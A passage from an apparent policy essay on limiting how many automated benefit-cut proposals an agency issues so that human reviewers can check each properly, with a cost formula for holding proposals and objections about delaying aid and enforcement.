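| Second approval of every case | 15 | 25, from the fourth day | Many cases reach the deadline unreviewed | Claimants |

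The second approval does worst because reviewers then reach only 175 cases a day. The intake limit does best during the peak, even though reviewers catch fewer errors than a larger team would. The system holds back the other 18 wrong proposals each day, and reviewers will miss four or five of them when they are eventually issued, so the final number of mistakes is about the same as with more staff. The limit lets the agency give each case its full 12 minutes without hiring anyone, but the agency waits longer for results.

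Whether that wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Holding a proposal until someone can review it properly is better than issuing it now if:

p × (m₁ − m₂) × H > (1 − p) × D

Here p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, m₁ is the share of errors that would get through now, and m₂ is the share after a full review. H is the harm of wrongly stopping a payment, and D is the harm of delaying a correct proposal.

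At the agency, p is 0.1 and m₂ is 0.25. Suppose delay costs £20 per correct proposal, after the agency recovers most of the overpayment. If the alternative is to let the proposal take effect unreviewed, m₁ is 1, and holding the proposal is better when a wrongful cut does more than £240 of harm. If the alternative is a rushed review, m₁ is 0.38, and holding the proposal is better when the harm exceeds about £1,400.

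A claimant who misses the rent and faces eviction probably suffers more than that. Someone who loses £5 a week for a month probably doesn't, so a rushed review may be better in that case. The agency should estimate H and D separately for each type of proposal, because delaying a correct decision to stop a large payment also costs more.

When volume keeps growing, adding staff or making a one-time cut in the work only postpones overload. Naito calculates that if work grows by 30% a year, doubling a team's capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the work postpones it by 11.4 years. To stay within capacity permanently, an organisation has to limit how fast the work grows or expand its team at the same rate.

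### Do limits delay help and enforcement?

When the invented agency holds back proposals, it mostly delays correct ones. Nine proposals in ten are right, so the agency postpones nine justified cuts for each wrong proposal it holds back.

Naito replies to this objection that an overloaded organisation rations review anyway, if not openly, then through growing queues and less careful checks. Naito also argues that the right to submit a case doesn't include a right to have it handled at once. Hospitals, for example, treat the most urgent patients first without turning the others away. Naito would also give time-critical proceedings a priority lane based on the formal type of case, so that nobody has to spend time judging the merits of each case before it can join.

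The argument for limiting automated decisions is convincing for proposals to take something away, because people keep their payments while they wait. It is much weaker for people who are asking for help. A patient in pain or a family applying for its first benefit payment has already made a request, so a limit only makes them wait longer. For these cases, the better options are more staff, automatic approval where a wrong approval does little damage, or a temporary payment until someone can decide.

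Enforcement agencies have a stronger objection, because a delay may benefit people who are doing harm. An agency can reduce that risk, but not remove it, by releasing the most serious cases first and checking a random sample of the rest.

An organization can also use a limit as an excuse to employ too few reviewers, as US Bank did with its caps. To guard against this, the agency could publish the number of proposals it is holding and the age of the oldest. If that number grows for two months in a row, the agency should have to hire reviewers or permanently narrow what the system does.
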